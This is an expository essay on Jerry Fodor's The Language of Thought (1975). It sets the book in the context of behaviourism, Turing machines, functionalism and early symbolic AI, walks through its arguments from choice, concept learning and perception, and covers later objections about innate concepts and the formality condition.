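# Jerry Fodor's The Language of Thought (1975) and the computational theory of mind

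## Psychology, logic and computers up to 1975

*The Language of Thought* (1975) is about what psychologists commit themselves to when they explain how people perceive, learn and decide. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) argued in it that the only plausible theories of these processes treat thinking as computation, that computation needs symbols to work on, and that people must therefore think in an inner language. Philosophers often call this language Mentalese, and it is not English or any other language people speak. Fodor took his doctorate at Princeton in 1960 and taught philosophy and psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until 1986, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*.

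The idea of a mental language is medieval, and William of Ockham first treated it systematically around 1323, as Rescorla (2019) notes in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. Fodor combined the idea with a theory of computation, which Ockham did not have. He was also arguing against much of the psychology and philosophy he grew up with, which had no place for inner symbols.

### Behaviourism and Chomsky's review

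Behaviourists wanted to explain what animals and people do in terms of things an outside observer can record. B. F. Skinner's standard experiment used a rat in a box with a bar on one wall. When the rat presses the bar, a food pellet drops into a tray, and the rat then presses more often; the pellet is a "reinforcer". If pressing delivers a pellet only when a light is flashing, the rat comes to press only then, and the light counts as a stimulus. The hours the rat has gone without food measure its drive. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957) Skinner proposed to explain human speech with the same few notions of stimulus, reinforcement and deprivation, and with very little reference to what went on inside the speaker.

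The linguist Noam Chomsky (1959) attacked this programme at length in *Verbal behavior by B. F. Skinner (review)*. He argued that the terms have a clear meaning in the box but lose it outside. Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the same person might have said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted", or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only answer that some other property of the painting was in control in each case. Nobody can identify that property until the person has spoken, so the stimulus cannot be used to predict the response. Proper names are a harder case for Skinner, who treated a name as a response under the control of the thing named. Chomsky replied that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by either.

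Chomsky made a similar objection to Skinner's use of "reinforcement". Skinner wrote that an artist is reinforced by the effect of the work on other people, who may be far away or not yet born. Chomsky argued that when the term is used this broadly, "X is reinforced by Y" just means "X wants Y" or "X likes Y", so a laboratory term has replaced the old mental vocabulary without changing what is being said.

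This argument is strong against Skinner's book but weaker as support for any particular replacement. Chomsky granted that the laboratory findings were real. He cited several dozen experiments in which people, usually without being aware of it, produced more of some kind of speech, such as plural nouns, when the experimenter responded with "good". He wrote that predicting the behaviour of a complex organism or machine should require knowledge of its internal structure and how it processes input, and he admitted that nobody could yet describe those factors precisely. Chomsky later explained that he had meant the review as a critique of behaviourist ideas about higher mental processes in general, and had picked Skinner because Skinner had worked them out most carefully.

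Psychologists were by then starting to supply the missing descriptions. One method was to record what people said as they thought aloud while solving a problem, then build a computer program that went through similar steps. Explanations of this sort involved goals, intermediate results and things held in memory, none of which an observer can see. By 1975 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had pioneered the method and so had a stake in its success, could call information-processing theory the leading point of view in cognitive psychology.

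### Turing machines and functionalism

The computational theory of mind takes its notion of computation from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells, and a scanner that sits over one cell at a time. The scanner can write a symbol, erase one, or move one cell left or right. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed table specifies what it does next, based only on its current state and the symbol under it.

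A simple Turing machine can add one to a number written as a row of strokes. The scanner starts at the left end and follows a table with two lines: on a stroke, move right and stay in the same state; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. Three strokes become four. The procedure requires no understanding of numbers, and each step is simple enough for clockwork to perform. Turing argued that some machine of this kind can carry out any symbolic procedure that a person could follow by rote. He also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate all the others if their tables are written on its tape, which is roughly what a programmable computer does. The suggestion that the mind works in a similar way predates most computers. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts made it in 1943, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

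Philosophers came to the idea of the mind as a computer through a different question: what is a mental state? Some held that to be in pain, or to believe that it will rain, is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. But a belief on its own produces no particular behaviour. Someone who thinks it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Others held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Hilary Putnam, who had supervised Fodor's doctorate, rejected both views in a 1967 paper, reprinted in 1975 as *The nature of mental states*. He proposed that pain is a functional state of the whole organism. A state is pain because of its place in a table like Turing's, but with sensory inputs and bodily movements instead of the tape, and with probabilities attached to the steps from state to state. On this view, called functionalism, a mental state is whatever plays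 a certain role among inputs, outputs and other mental states.

Putnam's main argument was that if pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain, that same state must occur in every creature that can feel pain, including mammals, reptiles and molluscs. The brain-state theorist has to make the same claim for every other psychological state, so the theory is false if a mammal and an octopus share even one, such as hunger, while their brains differ in the relevant respect. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case exists. He did not produce one, and he conceded that evolution had separately given octopuses and mammals nearly identical eyes and might conceivably have done the same with the brain state for pain. He offered functionalism as a vague empirical hypothesis that was more likely to be true.

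In a 1965 article, which Piccinini (2004) describes in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Fodor compared psychology to the study of engines. One can know that an engine needs something to lift its valves before knowing which part does this, and the part is a camshaft in some engines and something else in others. Similarly, psychologists first work out which functions the mind performs, and physiologists then look for the structures that perform them. In his book *Psychological Explanation* (1968), Fodor argued that one can believe in inner mental states that cause behaviour and still take them to be states of a physical thing. He was responding to the many philosophers who had accepted behaviourism because they thought the only alternative was dualism, the doctrine that the mind is a non-physical substance.

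People were slow to accept this point. The philosopher Georges Rey, a graduate student at Harvard in the early 1970s, recalls in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* that a professor there explicitly warned his class against the picture of the mind behind Chomsky's and Fodor's work at MIT. Rey walked over to MIT anyway in February 1974 and found Fodor teaching a seminar on the manuscript of *The Language of Thought*.

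Functionalism does not by itself imply that the mind computes, though many people at the time conflated the two ideas. The valve lifter in Fodor's engine example has a function but computes nothing. Piccinini traces the confusion to Putnam's and Fodor's writings of the 1960s, and Fodor admitted in 2000 that he had made this mistake in his 1968 work.

Putnam had identified mental states with the states of the machine, which raised a second problem. Fodor and Ned Block objected in 1972 that a machine table lists only finitely many states, whereas there seems to be no limit in principle to the number of different thoughts a person could have. The states in the table also have no parts, so they don't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. By contrast, a few symbols on the machine's tape can combine into endlessly many strings, and the same symbols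 can appear in a new order. In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor therefore looked for thoughts among the symbols instead of the states.

### How a rule about shapes can respect truth

The syntax of symbols is their form and the arrangement of their parts. Their semantics is what they refer to and the conditions under which they are true. The syntax of "Snow is white" includes the fact that it consists of three words in a certain order. Its semantics includes the fact that it is true if snow is white and false otherwise. From the late nineteenth century, logicians learned to write proofs so that anyone could check each step from the syntax alone.

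To follow the rule that any string of the form "P and Q" yields "P", a machine can copy the string letter by letter from the left and stop when it reaches the word "and". From "Whales are mammals and Paris is in France" it produces "Whales are mammals". It works equally well on the nonsense string "Blick and dax", producing "Blick", because the procedure doesn't depend on what the letters mean.

In the semantics of logic, a sentence made with "and" is true when both of its halves are true, and false otherwise. Each half can be true or false, so there are four cases.

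| P | Q | The machine starts from "P and Q" | The machine writes "P" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | false |

The machine starts from something true only in the first row, and what it writes there is also true. So the rule never leads from truth to falsehood, whatever sentences replace P and Q.

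A mechanical rule does not always preserve truth. A rule that turned "P or Q" into "P" would be just as easy to build, but if P is false and Q is true, it would derive a falsehood from a truth. Somebody who understands "and" and "or" has to choose the right rules, or some process has to select them. The machine can then follow the rules without understanding those words. The sentences must also have a suitable form. A procedure that copies whatever comes before "and" turns "Romeo and Juliet are in love" into "Romeo", which is not a sentence. Logicians invented notations with brackets and fixed forms partly to prevent such errors, and an inner language that supported this kind of reasoning would need similarly strict forms.

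The example matters because shape is a physical property. A key turns a lock because of its shape, and a pattern of voltages can open or close a circuit. Meaning does not seem to have physical effects in that way, and philosophers since Descartes had wondered how a purely physical thing could be rational. The example provides at least part of an answer. If the shapes of the symbols cause each step, and the rules fit the shapes to the meanings, then a chain of physical causes will also be a chain of good inferences. Fodor later called the tendency of thinking to lead from truths to truths "the most important fact we know about minds". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this remark in explaining his debt to Turing.

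This is only part of an answer, because the rule does not explain how "whale" comes to refer to whales or specify when a machine should apply the rule. Even a few premises allow endless valid steps, nearly all of them pointless, and a machine that chose steps at random would make no progress. The first AI programmers spent much of their effort on the problem of choosing which steps to take.

### Symbolic AI before Fodor's book

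Symbolic AI, which builds intelligent programs from explicit symbol structures and rules for changing them, was about twenty years old when *The Language of Thought* appeared. Newell and Simon, working with Cliff Shaw, had devised the Logic Theorist by 1955 and published on it in 1956. The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems, and one of its proofs was simpler than the book's.

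Their General Problem Solver followed in about 1957. Its central technique was means-ends analysis, which compares the current state with the goal, finds a difference, and picks an operation that reduces it. Newell and Simon illustrate this in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* with the equation AX + B = CX + D, where the goal is an expression with X alone on the left. Subtracting CX from both sides removes the unwanted CX on the right, subtracting B removes the unwanted B on the left, and dividing by A − C gives X = (D − B)/(A − C). Each step changes the equation's form but preserves its solution, much as the rule for "and" preserves truth, and the comparison with the goal determines which step comes next. Newell and Simon had drawn many of the program's basic mechanisms from records of people thinking aloud.

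Newell and Simon gave the general theory behind their programs in their Turing Award lecture on 20 October 1975, which was printed in March 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as containing symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. It also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. The definition further requires designation and interpretation. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon thought the logicians' game with meaningless tokens had lacked designation, and they traced its arrival in computing to 1956, when programmers began to use lists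 that held the addresses of other lists. An address in a computer's memory is a much simpler case of reference than a thought about whales.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon then proposed that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Sufficient" means that any such system, if large enough, can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. They used "general intelligence" to mean intelligence with the same scope as human action, within some limits of speed and complexity. They insisted that the hypothesis was an empirical claim and could be false.

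Their evidence was uneven. To support sufficiency, they could point to two decades of programs, but by their own account few of these worked at an expert level. The best-known exceptions were Arthur Samuel's checkers player and DENDRAL, a program for chemists. Programs that had to see, follow speech or move about fell far short of human performance. To support necessity, they relied on the psychological models and on the absence of serious competitors. They argued that neither the behaviourists nor the Gestalt psychologists had shown that their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in a complex task. This is a fair criticism of those two schools but weak support for the word "necessary", because the argument would fail if someone built an intelligent system on other principles.

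Fodor's book and the lecture both date from 1975, but neither started the movement. The symbol-processing view was already "very much in the air", as the philosopher Susan Schneider puts it. Fodor's theory later came to represent symbolic AI in philosophical debate, but he based it on the explanations psychologists were already giving of humans and other animals, not on what programs could do.

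## The argument of the 1975 book

Fodor's first chapter opens with an argument in seven numbered steps, which in paraphrase are:

1. The only models of cognitive processes with any plausibility treat them as computations.
2. Nothing can compute without a medium to compute in, and that medium is a system of representations.
3. A remotely plausible theory is better than none.
4. So we must provisionally accept that organisms have a system of representations.
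5. It is reasonable to try to find out what that system is like.
6. A reasonable way to find out is to work back from the details of whichever psychological theories look likely to prove true.
7. This may actually work, since one can give sample inferences of that kind that are at least plausible.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises, and step 4 follows from them. Steps 5 to 7 describe a research programme. Fodor thought only the programme's results could justify it. He called step 3 self-evident and spent most of the chapter defending steps 1 and 2.

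The conclusion holds only as long as we attribute cognitive processes to organisms and take the available theories of those processes seriously, so a better theory without representations would overturn it. Fodor wrote in a footnote that his goal was to work out the consequences of assuming that the mind computes, and he did not claim to have proved that it does.

Step 3 is more disputable than it looks, because a scientist can use a theory for lack of a better one without believing in everything it mentions. Many philosophers took this attitude to computational models, and expected talk of behavioral dispositions to eventually replace talk of inner states. Fodor replied that nobody had given any reason to think such a replacement possible. That is a good reason to keep using the models, but it doesn't oblige anyone to believe them.

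### Choosing what to do

Fodor's first case is deciding how to act. In his schema, an agent in some situation believes that certain actions are possible, works out what each would probably lead to, and ranks those consequences by preference. The choice is a function of the preferences and the probabilities, but Fodor did not specify which function. In the invented example below, a woman leaving for work multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. She values a dry walk home with her hands free at 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella at 8, and a soaking at 0.

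| Step | What she works out | What is not actual |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The sky is grey, with a 30% chance of rain later | The rain, which has not fallen and may never fall |
| Options | Take the umbrella or leave it | The action she will not perform |
| Consequences | If she takes it, she is dry but has to carry it. If she leaves it, she has a 30% chance of a soaking and a 70% chance of a dry walk with free hands | All of them so far, and most of them for good |
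| Preferences | 10, 8 and 0, as above | The outcomes she is ranking |
| Decision | Taking it scores 8; leaving it scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7; so she takes it | The action, until she performs it |

If she had put the chance of rain at 10%, leaving the umbrella would have scored 9 and she would have left it.

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to avoid a soaking, and the day stays dry. The soaking is part of her reason for taking the umbrella, but something that never happens cannot cause anything, so the cause must be something in her that represents the soaking. Fodor used this point to strengthen the case against behaviourism. Behaviourists counted only events in the environment as causes of behaviour, and neither a possible soaking nor her thought of it is such an event.

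The agent also has to represent her own action as an action of a certain kind. Fodor's example is the Reverend Spooner's slip of the tongue, "Will nobody pat my hiccup?" We assume Spooner wanted somebody to pick his hat up. To explain what he said, we have to mention a sentence he intended but never uttered.

Fodor admitted that people often act without weighing anything up. He needed only the claim that some agents are rational some of the time, and that when they are, something like this process connects their beliefs with their actions. He added that angels might be rational by reflex, so the schema is an empirical claim about earthly creatures. It is hard to reject because it is so close to common sense, but for the same reason it reveals little about the form of the representations.

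### Learning a concept

Not every change in what someone knows is learning. If a pill could produce knowledge of Latin, Fodor wrote, people who took it would acquire Latin without learning it. In concept learning, by contrast, a person's experiences are evidence for what they come to believe.

In the standard experiment, a subject sorts cards into piles and the experimenter signals whether each choice is right. In Fodor's example, each card shows a square or a circle in red or black, and the red circles belong in the same pile as the black squares. Fodor sets out the subject's experience as a table with a row for each trial, recording the response, whether the card had some property P, and the signal. Here is an invented run with two candidates for P.

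| Trial | Card | Does the subject put it in the pile? | Signal | Is it red? | Is it a red circle or a black square? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red circle | yes | right | yes | yes |
| 2 | black circle | no | right | no | no |
| 3 | red square | yes | wrong | yes | no |
| 4 | black square | no | wrong | no | yes |

After two trials, both "red" and "red circle or black square" fit. The third trial rules out "red", because the red square does not belong, and the fourth rules it out again. A subject who settles on "red circle or black square" now has a rule that also covers cards not yet shown. Fodor argued that the subject learns the rule by forming and testing hypotheses, which requires a format for recording the trials, a source of candidate rules, and a measure of how well the trials support each rule.

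Fodor claimed that nobody had proposed a theory of concept learning other than hypothesis testing. He thought that psychologists who spoke of "habit strength" were describing the confirmation of a hypothesis in different words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites an opposing argument, made by Susan Carey in 2009, that concept learning does not require hypothesis testing.

The trials always fit more than one rule. "Red circle or black square up to trial 50, and the reverse after that" also fits all four rows. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same point with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is in the sample observed so far and green, or outside the sample and blue. All the emeralds observed so far are green, so they are also grue. The observations therefore support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that the next emerald will be blue, just as well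 as they support "all emeralds are green".

A learner who expects green must have ranked the hypotheses on some basis other than the data. Fodor took that basis to be simplicity and argued that, as far as anyone could tell, simplicity depends on the words and syntax of a hypothesis. "Grue" looks complicated because English defines it with "green", "blue" and a clause about the sample. In a language whose basic words were "grue" and a word for things that are blue inside the sample and green outside it, "green" would need the long definition. So ranking by simplicity favours green only if "green" is simpler than "grue" in the learner's inner language.

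In a footnote, Fodor considered ranking the properties themselves instead of the words for them. He called this a step in the wrong direction because he wanted the rules of computation to apply to the form of symbols. So here he was relying on the computational view, not giving independent support for it.

An experimental finding gives more direct support. Jerome Bruner and his colleagues reported in 1956 that people prefer affirmative rules that use "and". They learn to sort cards showing red triangles together more easily than cards showing anything that isn't a triangle, or anything that is either triangular or red. Those rules pick out different sets of cards, so the comparison doesn't show that wording matters. But putting all the red triangles in one pile is the same act as putting everything that is not red or not a triangle in the other, and subjects who report the rule in the affirmative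 form typically learn it faster than those who don't. Because the sorting is identical, Fodor concluded that the difference must lie in how the subjects represent it.

### Perceiving a robin

Sense organs respond to physical properties, such as the frequency and amplitude of sound waves. Predicting when the ear will respond requires a physical description of the sound. But people usually make judgments in other terms, such as that there's a robin on the lawn or that it's time for tea. If perception is computational, Fodor argued, it must start from a description in physical terms, add background knowledge, and compute a description in a different and richer vocabulary. Many different scenes could have produced any given physical description, so the perceiver has to choose the best explanation and can choose wrongly, which is why illusions are possible.

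Fodor took the outline of this account from the empiricist philosophers, who had held that we infer tables and chairs from our sensations. He rejected their further claims that we are conscious of these sensations and cannot be wrong about them, and thought they had confused how perception works with what justifies our beliefs. He used speech as an example. There is good evidence that a listener's nervous system represents formants, the frequencies at which a speech sound is strongest, at an early stage. Yet listeners have no conscious access to formants. They hear words and, through them, meanings. To identify a sentence, the listener has to go through descriptions of its sound, its word structure and its syntax, and keep these apart even though they all describe the same utterance.

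The psychologist James Gibson was the best-known opponent of this approach. He held that perceivers detect abstract patterns that stay constant in the stimulation as other things change. Fodor replied that Gibson still had to explain how anyone detects those patterns. Saying that we perceive a bottle by detecting the pattern "bottle" would not help.

### From representations to a language

In the seven steps, Fodor refers only to a "representational system". He introduces the word "language" in his discussion of choice, where he remarks that he "might as well have said that the model presupposes a language" and gives several reasons.

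One is productivity, the unlimited range of possible thoughts, which Fodor and Block had already used as an objection to Putnam. The descriptions an agent might need of a situation, an option or a consequence can be arbitrarily complex, just as sentences can be arbitrarily long. Fodor knew that nobody acts on infinitely complex descriptions. His evidence for this unlimited capacity was that people can work out what to do in kinds of situation they have never met, as they can understand sentences they have never heard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that critics can reject the unlimited capacity because no finite creature could directly display it.

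The argument still works if the number of situations is finite. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to distinguish 1,048,576 situations, so a creature that can combine twenty symbols doesn't need a separate symbol for each situation. This version supports a system with parts that combine, but it does not show that the combinations are sentences.

Fodor's other reasons concern meaning. To describe a situation, an agent needs symbols that refer to things, and descriptions that are true or false of them. The agent must also be able to represent merely possible situations, such as the soaking. Spoken languages can do all of this.

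A map can do much of what a language can. It combines a few kinds of symbol in endless arrangements, refers to places, can be accurate or inaccurate, and can show a road nobody has built. Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats find their way with "cognitive maps", and Rescorla reports a broad consensus today that mammals navigate by representing the layout of their surroundings. A rat that compared two routes on such a map and took the shorter one would fit Fodor's schema for choice without using inner sentences. Fodor's account of perception doesn't show that inner sentences are needed either, because a series of descriptions in different vocabularies need not contain anything like "not" or "or".

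Maps and pictures seem to lack those logical words. As Rescorla observes, the negation of a map is not a map. The chapter's best evidence for a sentence-like medium is therefore the work on concept learning, in which subjects handle rules with "not" and "or" and find one form of a rule harder than another form of the same rule. The rest of the chapter supports the weaker claim that organisms have structured representations of some kind. In a footnote to the discussion of choice, Fodor leaves open whether the representations are images, semaphore signals or sentences of Japanese.

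At the end of the chapter Fodor also conceded that he had shown "at best" that there is a language of computation, since thinking is something a person does, whereas the processing of formants happens in the person's nervous system. He argued that psychology need not respect this distinction, and compared those who insisted on it to the Aristotelians who complained that Galileo's mechanics treated earthly and heavenly bodies alike. But the distinction does affect the scope of his conclusion, because an inner code for speech sounds could exist even if beliefs and decisions worked in some other way.

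### Why the language is not English

Fodor argues that the inner language is not the language the thinker speaks. His first reason is that animals and infants also choose, learn and perceive. Psychologists explain what they do with the same kinds of theory used for speakers, so the inner language must be available to creatures that don't speak.

His other reason is that children have to learn their first language. *Fodor on imagistic mental representations* (Burnston, 2020) explains that Fodor held that to learn a word is to learn the rule for applying it, by forming and testing hypotheses about it. A child learning "dog" must be able to represent the hypothesis that the word applies to dogs. The child can't do this in English, which it is still learning. Fodor further concluded that the concepts themselves must be innate, and this became one of the main targets of his critics.

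The appeal to animals and infants shows that some thinking takes place without a spoken language, but it leaves open whether adults who have learned English do some of their thinking in it. It is also hard to combine with the evidence for logical structure. Fodor supported Bruner's finding with a 1972 experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, in which people had to state the rule behind a set of examples. Rules with "and" were again easier than rules with "or", and each "not" made a rule slightly harder. But Fodor himself noted that the system these subjects were using was English. The best evidence that the medium of thought is like a language therefore comes from people who already speak one. It is much less certain that animals and infants, who provide the evidence that the medium isn't a spoken language, have a command of "not" and "or".

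In his argument from first-language learning, Fodor argues that if a child learns the word "or" by testing hypotheses about what it means, the child must already have some inner equivalent of "or". The argument depends on whether children really learn such words this way.

### The later chapters

In chapter 2, besides the argument about first languages, Fodor answered Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous objection to private languages. On the usual reading, Wittgenstein had argued that no language could have words that refer to sensations only the speaker can know about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, this argument poses little threat to Mentalese, because Mentalese words can refer to dogs, cities and numbers just as English words can.

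In the next two chapters, Fodor carried out the programme of steps 5 to 7, using data from linguistics and cognitive psychology. In the chapter on linguistics, he treated understanding a sentence as translating it into the inner code. Many linguists thought that hearers replace a word with its definition, so that "bachelor" becomes "unmarried man". Fodor argued that the evidence was against this. If he was right, the inner vocabulary is roughly as rich as that of English, rather than a small set of elementary concepts.

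In the chapter on psychology, Fodor asked whether people also think in images. Burnston describes the experiments Fodor relied on. In one, a subject hears the words "capital P" and then has to match them to a letter on a display. Fodor found it natural to suppose that the subject forms an image of the letter before the display appears, then compares the two. In another, subjects trace an imagined figure and answer questions about it. They have more trouble answering by pointing to visual targets than by speaking, but when the questions are about words they have heard, speaking is harder.

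Fodor accepted that images play a part in thinking, but he denied that an image alone could be a thought. A picture of a man climbing a hill could just as well be a picture of a man sliding down it. A picture that shows John is tall also shows whether he is fat and whether he is standing. Fodor argued that a picture can be true or false only when someone interprets it in a particular way. He therefore held that the mind uses images "under a description" written in Mentalese. His claim that pictures cannot be true or false by themselves is now widely disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

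Burnston objects that this makes images redundant. If the mind draws an image from an inner description and then needs another description to use it, it could pass the information along in words without drawing the image. He tests the point on a pulley problem that Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon analysed. A program working from a list of sentences needed 138 search steps to solve it, and one working from a diagram needed seven, because the diagram grouped related facts by location. Burnston argues that on Fodor's account the system would need that grouping in sentence form before it could draw a useful diagram.

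He admits that images might still have a role if they were easier to remember, or if some mental processes could take only images as input. He thinks such replies do not fit Fodor's general style of argument. But under steps 5 to 7, psychologists should use just this kind of evidence to settle the nature of the inner code, so it is hard to see why Fodor could not have used these replies.

The short concluding chapter, "Scope and Limits", is about what this kind of psychology can explain. In a passage that Burnston quotes, Fodor wrote that cognitive theories interpret physical changes as changes of information, "with the effect of exhibiting the rationality of mental processes." Such a theory explains a belief by showing how it follows sensibly from other beliefs and from what the senses supply. It therefore cannot explain a mental state whose cause is not also a reason for it. For example,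 a chemist might be able to explain how the imaginary Latin pill worked, but a cognitive psychologist could not.

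## Objections, symbolic AI and Fodor's own limits, 1976 to 2000

On Fodor's theory, to believe that it will rain is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning, stored so that it can guide inference and action. Philosophers say such a sentence is in the person's "belief box", a placeholder for whatever psychologists discover about how beliefs work.

In *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1977) called this picture too simple. The designer of a chess program had told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no symbol in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer match between beliefs and inner symbols in people.

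A chess program could end up like this if it rated each position by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so moves that bring the queen out would get high ratings, even though no line of the program singles out that piece.

Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by separating representations from the rules that operate on them. A chess program must represent the position of the pieces, because it computes with that information, but it need not represent the rules it follows. Similarly, a machine that copies "P" from "P and Q" needs no sentence describing that rule. Fodor's theory requires an explicit rule only when consulting the rule is one of the steps that lead to the behaviour.

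Fodor similarly set aside beliefs that people hold in the everyday sense but have never considered, such as the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter. He limited his theory to beliefs that play a part in some actual mental process. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If someone acts on an apparent belief and psychologists find no matching representation, a defender can always reply that the belief was only implicit in the rules. To rule that out, psychologists need separate evidence about the steps a person goes through, such as how long the person takes and what mistakes they make.

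### Learning and understanding an inner language

Simon Blackburn argued in 1984 that an inner language leads to an infinite regress. If understanding the English word "cat" means representing in Mentalese that it refers to cats, then understanding the Mentalese word should require another language to represent what that word refers to, and so on.

Fodor had dealt with this point in 1975. People interpret the English they hear, but they think in Mentalese without hearing or interpreting it. He compared the mind to a computer, in which a program translates the programmer's language into machine code, but the machine code needs no translation because the circuits are built to run it. As Rescorla points out, people understand Mentalese in a weaker sense, since they use its symbols in keeping with their meanings. For example, they infer "P" from "P and Q" but not from "P or Q". That stops the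 regress, but Fodor still has to explain how a mechanism that interprets nothing can use symbols appropriately.

Margaret Atherton and Robert Schwartz had raised a regress objection in 1974. If children learn English by testing hypotheses in Mentalese, and learned Mentalese the same way, they would need a third language for their hypotheses about Mentalese, and so on. Fodor replied that children do not learn Mentalese, because it is innate.

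### Innate concepts

Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept by testing hypotheses. In his 2008 version of the argument, a learner trying to acquire the concept *green or triangular* has to consider the hypothesis that the things in a certain group are the ones that are green or triangular, then check it against examples. But to consider that hypothesis, the learner must already be able to think of things as green or triangular. The examples can show which things belong in the group, but they cannot supply the concept. Because Fodor saw no other serious account of concept learning, he concluded that people do not learn concepts.

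Fodor thought that very few words have definitions, so he could not soften this conclusion by supposing that people build most of their concepts out of a few innate ones. According to Rey, this left Fodor treating as innate nearly every concept expressed by a word without meaningful parts. Patricia Churchland in 1986 and Hilary Putnam in 1988 were among those who found this incredible. The innate concepts would have to include *carburettor*, and Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated future inventions.

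Fodor's view is less strange than this makes it sound, because by "innate" he meant only "unlearned". He agreed that babies cannot think about carburettors and that people need the right experiences before they can. But he thought those experiences *trigger* the concept, much as exposure to a virus gives someone a cold, rather than serving as evidence. During a year at Oxford, Fodor had attended lectures by Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied how simple stimuli set off built-in behaviour in animals. The philosopher Michael Devitt once told Fodor that he had called the view "wildly implausible" in print, but that it looked better once he took triggering into account. Fodor agreed that this was his view, but worried that it was "still pretty implausible".

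In 1998 Fodor discussed a difficulty with triggering. If experience only triggers concepts, almost anything could in principle trigger *doorknob*, but people usually get the concept from doorknobs, which suggests that they learn it from examples. Rey thinks triggering could take the form of testing hypotheses, with the innate concepts as the candidates. In that case a concept could be both innate and learned.

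Other philosophers and psychologists rejected the premise that learning a concept means testing hypotheses. Eric Margolis proposed in 1998 that a child can acquire a symbol for a kind of animal by learning what such animals typically look like and assuming that they share a hidden nature. Fodor replied that this was not really learning, but Margolis and Stephen Laurence insisted in 2011 that it was.

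Susan Carey's account is more detailed and draws on her experiments with young children. In her best-known example, children memorise the list "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean. They learn the first few meanings one at a time, then notice that each new word in the list goes with one more object, and extend the pattern to the rest. Fodor and Rey objected that a child who can notice this pattern must already have the ideas that Carey wants to explain. Carey has replied, and the argument continues.

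Part of this dispute is about which changes count as learning, and experiments alone will not settle that. The dispute also matters less to Mentalese than one might expect, because Fodor's argument applies to any theory on which people have concepts, whether or not they think in an inner language. But his 1975 argument that Mentalese cannot be English also assumed that children learn words by testing hypotheses. If Carey is right about number words, that argument does not cover them.

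### Form, meaning and mechanical reasoning

Fodor stated his theory more exactly in a 1980 paper, "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, an anthology on philosophy, psychology and AI. Fodor distinguished two claims. According to the *representational* theory of mind, a propositional attitude, such as a belief or a wish, is a relation between a person and a mental representation. The *computational* theory adds that mental processes depend only on the form of these representations, not on their meaning, reference or truth. Fodor called this the formality condition. He admitted that he could not define "form" precisely, and spoke loosely of the shapes of symbols.

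One of Fodor's examples is Oedipus, who wants to marry Jocasta without knowing she is his mother. "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman, but Oedipus courts her because he thinks of her as Jocasta. To predict what he will do, a psychologist needs to know both whom he is thinking of and how he represents her. The two representations differ in form, so a process that responds only to form can treat them differently.

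The condition also excludes a good deal from psychology. Knowledge depends on truth, because nobody can know something false. Strictly speaking, then, a psychologist who accepts the condition can study belief but not knowledge.

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor argued that this theory explains how rational thought can be mechanical. A brain could reason well by applying rules to Mentalese sentences, as a machine applies the rule for "and", without any part of it having to understand the sentences.

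This shows that a physical thing could reason, but not that people reason this way. It is also most convincing for deduction. Fodor wanted to explain how people weigh evidence too, and logicians have no agreed formal rules for that.

Stephen Stich concluded in 1983 that if thoughts cause one another only through their form, psychologists could state their laws in terms of form and stop mentioning what thoughts are about. Fodor wanted to keep laws about content, such as the rough law that people who expect rain and want to stay dry take umbrellas. According to Devitt's *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways* (1991), Fodor replied that the laws of psychology concern content, while the mechanisms that make those laws hold are formal. He compared this to the rough law that tall parents have tall children. Geneticists can explain the mechanism behind that law without mentioning height.

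Fodor had a good reason for keeping laws about content. Two people who expect rain might store that belief in symbols of different shapes and reach for their umbrellas after different computations. A law about content covers both people, but a law about the shapes one person uses would miss the other.

Devitt was not persuaded, because he thought Fodor's extra level explained nothing that the other did not. Without this requirement, anyone could save a discredited folk theory by saying that it holds "at a different level". He also criticised Fodor for treating "formal" and "syntactic" as near synonyms. A spoken sentence and its written copy have the same syntax but very different physical shapes. The formality condition could therefore be a claim about the brain's hardware or about how symbols function in a system, and an argument for one is not an argument for the other.

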